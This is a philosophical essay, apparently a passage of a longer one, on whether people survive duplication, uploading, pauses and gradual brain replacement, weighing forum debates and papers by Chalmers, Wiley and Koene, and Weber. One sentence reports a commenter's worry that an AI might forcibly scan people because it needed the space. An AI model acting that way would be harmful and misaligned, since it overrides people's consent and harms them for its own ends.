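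Others share Dentin's view. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky considers a conscious program that someone stops, copies and restarts in two places, where one successor will see red and the other green. He writes that it seems the program should anticipate each colour with 50% probability. The post *The I-Less Eye* calls it uncontroversial that you have a 50% chance of finding yourself the original. A commenter there disagreed, anticipating a 100% chance of being the copy and a 100% chance of being the original, because both people would remember anticipating this.

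Part of the disagreement comes from considering the question at different times. Suppose the two duplicates wake in identical dark rooms, and each can buy a ticket that pays $10 if there is a dot on their own forehead. Exactly one has a dot and neither knows which, so a ticket is worth $5. After the accident with 99 copies, a ticket that pays $10 to whoever is on Earth is worth ten cents, which is Dentin's 1%. TheOtherDave was answering the night before, when there is one person and nothing is hidden from them. lavalamp said that the 50% expressed uncertainty about which future self the question referred to. TheOtherDave had no such uncertainty, because the question referred to both. That seems right for the night before, though Dentin's figures are right once the duplicates are in the dark rooms. To apply those figures earlier, Dentin would have to show that a person should reason as if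 they already lacked knowledge that only their successors will lack.

### Can anyone choose to feel what a copy feels?

The post *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self* argues that when a brain is gone, its consciousness is gone, even if a copy exists elsewhere. In the comments, torekp replied that "I will find myself on Mars" and "someone else will, and will remember my life" describe the same events in different words. An opponent objected that a choice of words cannot change what someone experiences. They could not start seeing what Barack Obama sees by deciding to identify with him, and they did not expect to experience stepping out of the machine on Mars, however much they wanted to identify with the clone there.

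torekp agreed that separate bodies do not share experiences. TheOtherDave could agree too, since the Dave at the beach will never feel the weight of the bowling ball. Their claim was about the earlier Dave, who will have two successors with different sensations. Even Zuboff, who thinks that there is only one person involved, does not expect one body to feel what happens to the other.

The opponent still has a point about the earlier Dave. People who look forward to something usually think they are predicting an experience, and torekp's answer turns that prediction into a choice of words. torekp asked how anyone could tell from the inside whether looking forward to the Mars traveller's life is selfish anticipation or a kind of empathy. People don't normally wonder this about their own next week, but that may be only because they have never been copied and have just one future to look forward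 to.

### Deciding between future selves

A commenter named Shmi asked a more practical question: if TheOtherDave hates losing at bowling, should they practise before the scan or do something more enjoyable? TheOtherDave said they would practise, since they expected to bowl. If they also wanted to show off their abs at the beach, they would do sit-ups. Without enough time for both, they would have to compromise. They weren't sure how, but they would not treat either outing as happening less than the other. They were even less sure what they would do if someone planned to switch off the simulation after the match, and said they might care less about winning or a lot more.

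Shmi's loose rule was to care very much about a simulation that went on living after their body died, and not much about one that ended with the game. Friedenbach would gladly sign up, for his family's sake, for a service that replaced him with a copy if he died, but he put the chance that he would experience the copy's life at about zero. TheOtherDave could sign up for the same service while expecting something different from it.

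The missing rule matters most when someone is choosing whether to be copied at all. Suppose a day at home is worth 10 to them, and copying would leave that day unchanged and give the copy a day worth 6. If they divide their expectation equally between the two, they expect an average of 8, and should refuse if they care only about what they will experience. If they care about both successors and add the two days together, they get 16 and should accept. TheOtherDave's probabilities fit more naturally with adding, but TheOtherDave never said that the values add up.

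Surviving through a copy is not always welcome. TheOtherDave described someone who wants to stop existing and destroys their own brain in a scan, then asked xxd whether building a duplicate from the scan would violate that person's wishes. TheOtherDave expected xxd to say no, because xxd considers the duplicate somebody else. xxd said "maybe", and wondered whether the dead person had given permission for copies and whether anyone owns such a right. The case should trouble TheOtherDave more than it troubled xxd, since by the loose standard the duplicate *is* the person who wanted to stop existing.

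### Does deleting one of many identical copies harm anyone?

If 99 people will arrive on Mars needing warm gloves, Dentin has an overwhelming reason to pack for Mars. TheOtherDave would first have to decide whether 99 people with the same need count 99 times or once. APMason had considered an extreme version of this question, in which a thousand simulations of one person walk through the same surroundings and have exactly the same experiences. If someone switches one off, APMason said, nobody has died, because a person *is* their mental states and different people must have different mental states. TheOtherDave gave xxd a similar reason for treating copies as one person. TheOtherDave cared about the information, and cared much less whether someone with no unique information lived or died.

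An unnamed commenter objected that switching off a simulation reduces how much of the person exists. Suppose every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, and someone tosses a quantum coin and kills you if it lands heads. You are still alive in half of the branches, so by APMason's reasoning nobody has died.

Another unnamed commenter accepted that the number of perfect copies measures how much of a person exists, but saw no reason to value it. Gaining ten pounds also increases how much of someone exists, by a different measure. A spare copy is useful because it reduces the risk of losing the person completely. The branches after the coin toss also aren't identical, since half of them contain a body and a grieving family. This answers the coin case well, but it doesn't answer the case of the thousand simulations.

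A further reply asked what exactly one would be counting, and whether a simulation counts double if it runs on thicker transistors with twice as many atoms, or if it checks every result. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky similarly asks whether a program that runs redundantly on three processors has three times as much experience. When asked about several bowling simulations, lavalamp was also unsure, but leaned towards a 50% chance of bowling for any number of identical simulations and N/(N+1) for N different ones.

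These questions make it hard to count copies, but refusing to count them also creates a problem. If identical copies add nothing, a thousand simulations of the same person in agony contain no more suffering than one, and switching off 999 of them would not reduce it. APMason's premise suggests this conclusion. TheOtherDave's remark was about living and dying, so they could hold that repeated pain is worse while repeated existence is no better, but they would need a reason to treat the two differently.

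The thousand simulations stay identical only while their surroundings match. Once one sees something the others don't, it holds information that exists nowhere else. By TheOtherDave's standard, deleting it would then matter very little after a second, but a great deal after ten years.

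## Does it matter whether the change is gradual or abrupt?

xxd thought that scanning a person and destroying the original was killing, but was willing to turn into a machine slowly. In xxd's version, somebody cuts out one part of the brain, puts in a silicon part that works with the remaining neurons, and carries on for years until no biological brain is left. xxd did not claim to survive this completely. Each removed part dies, and at the end "I'm still dead, but my memories live on". But xxd would keep living and thinking along the way, as part of a hybrid, and a sudden replacement would take that transition away. When somebody offered a choice between a near-certain destructive upload and a 5% chance of surviving without one, xxd chose the upload as better than nothing, while still expecting to be dead.

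TheOtherDave wanted to know what an ordinary life preserves that copying loses. They called it X and looked for it by elimination:

1. An ordinary person has X. A duplicate lacks it, or at least nobody can show that the duplicate has it.
2. An ordinary person keeps X from one year to the next.
3. Over that year the person's atoms, energy levels, quantum states and information all change.
4. If X can stay the same while something else changes, X doesn't depend on that thing.
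5. So X doesn't depend on atoms, energy levels, quantum states or information.

That ruled out everything about people that TheOtherDave knew of, and they had no idea what X could be. They added that if a change of quantum states amounted to death, they were dying constantly, even while writing the comment. In that case, they saw no reason to prefer a replacement who appears in an airplane seat slightly closer to their mother's house over one who appears in the house immediately.

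The fourth step needs more support, because X might depend on *how* a person's atoms change even if it doesn't depend on which atoms they are. A choir can replace every singer over forty years and remain the same choir, because each newcomer joins singers who are already there. If all the singers quit on Monday and forty strangers turned up on Tuesday with the same programme, most people would call it a new choir. A choir's identity may therefore depend on overlap between old and new singers, even though no individual singer is essential.

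xxd gave this kind of answer. Some of xxd's cells were years old, some inert matter had been there since birth, and the memories ran on without a break. Copying someone and destroying the original has no such continuity, and xxd compared it to a bacterium budding off a new cell. TheOtherDave agreed about the facts. Ordinary life has physical continuity, a slow change into a machine has it too, and an instantaneous copy doesn't. They were even content to describe the choice to a patient as one between keeping a single body alive and letting it die while another comes into existence.

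After that concession, continuity is an obvious candidate for X. TheOtherDave doesn't value continuity, but the argument hasn't ruled it out. xxd said they valued not being killed, and couldn't say why the copy wasn't them. They could have just said that they valued an unbroken physical history.

xxd also worried that people would use TheOtherDave's view to justify scanning others by force, on the grounds that uploads waste fewer resources, or that an AI might do it because it needed the space. TheOtherDave opposed forced scanning too. They wanted people to make informed choices about whether and how they go on existing, and thought that refusing a scan to someone who wants one interferes with this as well. None of this requires a theory of identity. A surgeon who operates on a patient against their will wrongs them even if they wake up healthy.

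### How long a pause can a person survive?

Friedenbach required that a mind keep running, which he called computational continuity. Sleep meets this requirement because a sleeping brain keeps working and merely fails to store memories. General anaesthesia worried him because he understood it to shut down the brain regions associated with consciousness, so a different person might wake up after the operation. He admitted he needed to learn more about how it works. Cryonics worried him too, because he didn't know whether freezing and revival slow the brain's processing or stop it, but he kept his membership.

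Friedenbach based this on a tentative theory that consciousness is what physical interaction feels like from the inside. In this theory, particles share a minimal experience for as long as they interact, and a brain merges a vast number of these into one. If the interaction stops, the experience ends, and any later experience is a new one. Friedenbach wasn't convinced of the theory, and accepted that without it his view would reduce to causal continuity. Another commenter objected that a program for calculating pi contains routines that add and multiply, but none of them calculates pi a little bit. Consciousness might likewise belong only to the whole process.

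TheOtherDave asked how long a pause has to be to end a person: an hour, a minute, a millisecond or a nanosecond. They also asked how the person would know. If TheOtherDave had secretly put Friedenbach in stasis overnight and then told him, Friedenbach would have to conclude that he wasn't the man who had gone to bed. If he were never told, he would live out his life without knowing. Friedenbach replied to the second question that a false memory of winning the lottery doesn't make anyone rich, and that a traveller who steps out on Mars could be just as wrong about having left Earth. He is right that people can be wrong about their own past, but this doesn't settle how long the pause has to be.

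Yudkowsky, who joined the thread, thought no length of pause could be special. A Planck time is far shorter than anything that happens in a neuron, so even a working brain is still for at least a quintillion Planck times before a cell fires. On a slow enough clock, fifty years in a freezer would be one tick. He saw no basic difference between fast and slow computation, and didn't know what "computational continuity" could mean apart from causal continuity. Another commenter pointed out that ordinary computers pause between clock ticks, so if a pause meant death, an AI would die billions of times a second.

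Friedenbach denied that his view implied this. He said that a computer that switches rapidly between tasks keeps a mind going, even though the mind runs in bursts. But he thought that saving the mind to a disk, cutting the power and restarting later does end it, because the parts of the machine lose their connection with one another and settle into thermal noise. A critic replied that the noise sets in long before the next tick of the computer's clock, so a pause of an hour is no different from a pause of a nanosecond. Friedenbach, a physicist, answered that a system can show order at some frequencies and only noise at others.

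That may give him a principled place to draw a line, but it doesn't explain why anyone's survival should depend on that line. The file on the disk determines what the restarted mind thinks next, just as the running circuits did. And if someone's brain fell completely silent in an icy accident and then recovered, Friedenbach would have to say that the person who recovered was someone else. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, describes as unsubstantiated the claim that an interrupted stream of consciousness ends a person.

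*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) puts the break in a more plausible place. On its definition, a physical system continues as long as its earlier states help to cause its later ones along some path through the system itself. The parts can all change, and a process can even move to new hardware. Continuity fails if, at some moment, every such path ends and the next state comes entirely from outside the system. A frozen brain continues because its preserved structure shapes what it does after thawing. A brain built from a stored scan does not continue the original, unless the storage counts as part of the system. Friedenbach could use this definition to forbid uploading in his cryonics contract and stop worrying about anaesthesia.

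### Speeding up gradual replacement

Chalmers gives an argument for slow replacement that doesn't rely on a feeling that slow is safer. He imagines a man called Dave who has 1% of his brain replaced each month by a silicon circuit that works exactly as the old tissue did. Dave after one month is surely still Dave. Each later month also leaves him the same person he was the month before, and since identity is transitive, the wholly artificial Dave after 100 months is Dave too. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one small replacement can end a person, or that Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree. Either answer raises the possibility that the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain is killing people.

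Chalmers then speeds the process up from years to hours, minutes and seconds, and finally replaces everything at once. He finds it hard to see where a difference in principle would arise. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages help to pass identity along, as they do when a ship is replaced plank by plank. He doesn't settle the matter, but he is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind and reasonably confident that people would survive it. A cryonics patient could still be uploaded gradually if doctors revived the brain first.

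He also expects gradual uploading to convince most people, because their friends and relatives would report afterward that everything seems the same. But they would report this whether or not they had survived. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for revival, one respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would stay enthusiastic by definition.

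Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that a person survives both methods or neither. They assume that both produce the same artificial brain, atom for atom, and connect them through an imaginary middle case in which tiny devices replace every neuron at once. This differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. But even a device right beside a neuron is 10 to 100 microns from it, and over a whole brain those gaps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. It would be odd if a person could survive that total distance but not a few metres across an operating room.

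The switch differs from slow replacement only in speed, and even slow replacement, if finished in 100 days, means replacing 10,000 neurons every second. If speed matters, either there is an exact rate at which people start to die, or faster procedures produce a brain that contains a blend of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd when the finished brains are identical. They deny that this is the puzzle of when a shrinking heap of sand stops being a heap. Everyone agrees that a heap differs from a single grain, but people disagree about whether the switch differs from slow replacement in its outcome at all.

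The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car is still the same car after years of repairs, but if the mechanics throw away every part overnight and build the same model from new ones, the owner gets a different car. He explains this by *immanent causation*, in which an object's own earlier states cause its later ones. In his toy model, an object has 100 parts, and a new part takes three units of time to settle in and count as old.

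| Parts replaced per unit of time | Old parts among the 100 causing the next state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 70 |
| All at once | 0 |

Immanent causation supplies the X that TheOtherDave was looking for, because it can last through a complete change of matter and still be missing from a copy. But the model gives little reason to go slowly. The share of parts that are still settling in at any moment is the settling-in time divided by the length of the whole procedure. If an artificial neuron needed three seconds to settle in, that share would be only 5% even in a replacement that took one minute. Only near-instantaneous replacement is much different, and Weber accepts that in some borderline cases it may be indeterminate whether the person survives. He would choose the gradual version himself and thinks this preference is rational.

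TheOtherDave could agree with that too, since they never called it irrational to care about continuity. TheOtherDave's test gives the same answer as Wiley and Koene. With the illustrative weights from the earlier tables, a person whose brain has become silicon still scores full marks for memory, personality and location. Even if the new brain counts as having no bodily resemblance to the old one, the total is 0.8, whether the change took 100 months or an instant.

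Other recent work is less favorable to uploading of any kind. Wang (2026) argues that an upload without consciousness would be pointless, and that a conscious upload's consciousness would belong to "it" and no longer to "me". *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026), listed on PhilPeople, considers the reverse process, in which biological neurons are gradually put into a silicon system, and concludes that the optimistic view of gradual uploading contains deep tensions.

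Philosophers are split on whether people would survive a teleporter that rebuilds them from new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that they would survive, and 31% towards the view that they would die. Of those who favoured a psychological account of identity, 67% chose survival, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological account. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, covered 1,785 philosophers and included a question about uploading itself. But PhilPapers' *Survey questions* describes uploading only as "brain replaced by digital emulation", which fits a hundred-month replacement as well as a scan, so the answers don't separate people who would accept one and refuse the other.

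### How much change can one person survive?

xxd tested TheOtherDave with a series of cases. If their body lived on but their memories and ways of interacting were gone, TheOtherDave said, they would have ceased to exist and left a living body behind. The same would be true if somebody else's memories and ways of interacting replaced theirs. With partial loss they would cease to exist at some point, but it was hard to say where. Restoring a backup from six months ago would cost them some experience, perhaps valuable, and they were content to say that the same person continued. But they didn't think it would be wrong to say that the restoration destroyed a person.

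In another case, a scan destroys a person, and somebody stores the data, grows a clone and loads the data into it. xxd asked how many deaths this involved. TheOtherDave answered that they still existed, and that several trillion cells had died. They added that if the clone had been somebody before the loading, that person was gone.

The speed of the change doesn't affect these answers, which depend on comparing the person at the beginning with the person at the end. That comparison can give a different result from following the steps in between. Suppose, for illustration, that someone's resemblance to their present self starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 a year, with the same threshold of 0.55 as before.

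| Comparison | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Any year and the next | 0.98 | Same person |
| Today and 22 years on | 0.56 | Same person |
| Today and 23 years on | 0.54 | Different person |
| Today and 40 years on | 0.20 | Different person |

The person changes no more in the twenty-third year than in any other. Someone who cares about an unbroken chain, as xxd did, can say that one person lived through all forty years, while someone who cares about direct resemblance has to say that the person of today is eventually gone, even though nobody died.

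TheOtherDave leaned towards direct resemblance. They were not comfortable saying that living for a thousand years would preserve "me". Wiley and Koene allow for this by separating identity from survival, so that someone can lose every trace of their childhood identity without the child having died. A slow upload would therefore not prevent drift. If each new part worked slightly differently from the old one, xxd could go through the whole process without ever being frightened and end up as somebody the original would not recognize.

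It is unclear how much drift TheOtherDave would accept. They told xxd that losing their memories and patterns of interaction would end them. But in the later thread with Friedenbach they said that a very wide range of possible minds would preserve their identity, and that most of those minds would lack most of TheOtherDave's memories. They were still uncomfortable with the idea that a simulation built from their online posts would be them, even if its builder started from a detailed template of people like them.

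### What would an upload have to keep?

The discussion then turned to which parts of a brain matter. One commenter thought that a small region at the front of the brain and a large chunk of memories might be enough. Another pointed out that general knowledge would be missing. TheOtherDave didn't identify much with their own general knowledge and wasn't sure why they should mind having it replaced with an off-the-shelf encyclopedia. The second commenter replied that general knowledge includes what a person's spouse looks like and the fact that the person loves their spouse. TheOtherDave agreed that they would prefer not to lose what they knew about their husband.

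They proposed splitting each concept in two. People's ideas of an omelette have much in common, so a shared encyclopedia could store the common part once, and each upload would store only the settings that make its own idea different. Memories of learning to cook an omelette, or of burning one, would stay with the individual and refer to the shared concept. If the common part takes a million bits and the personal part a thousand, seven billion separate copies of both would take about 7,000 trillion bits. Sharing the common part would reduce that to about 7 trillion.

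The encyclopedia could even cover the husband. His father, his stepmother and TheOtherDave's mother all know different things about him, so the encyclopedia would hold the core facts, and each person's profile would record which of those facts they know and add their own experiences and beliefs. TheOtherDave suspected that life stories might compress well too, because people overestimate how unique theirs are.

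The other commenter doubted that anyone could reduce an omelette to a list of settings, and thought simulating the neurons would be more accurate. TheOtherDave couldn't say what the settings would be and didn't expect them to correspond to English words. The commenter also worried that minds with overlapping perspectives might not work properly. TheOtherDave agreed that sharing perspectives would change people, but valued sharing them more than keeping minds separate.

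A more serious objection concerned opinions. One commenter's general knowledge included the "facts" that *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* was one of the best television shows ever made and that Pink Floyd were uninteresting, while their boyfriend's included the opposite. People experience such opinions as facts, and the commenter would lose their sense of self if an encyclopedia overwrote those opinions.

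TheOtherDave answered in about 2016 that the proposal would share only the show and leave the opinions alone. By then they also cared less about such things. They would accept perfect recall of every episode, even if it replaced a vague memory of the soap opera that one of the characters was obsessed with, and they didn't think that memory was worth preserving just because nobody else had exactly the same one. They gave the example of their taste for peppers, which had changed after the stroke, and suspected there were "a million other things like that".

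The pepper example is good evidence that one small preference can change without threatening a person's sense of self, but it is weaker evidence about the million others. Losing any one of them might be harmless, as each year in the table is, but losing them all could leave a different person. The personal settings are a tiny fraction of the data in TheOtherDave's scheme, but without them and the individual's memories, the encyclopedia would describe TheOtherDave no better than anybody else.
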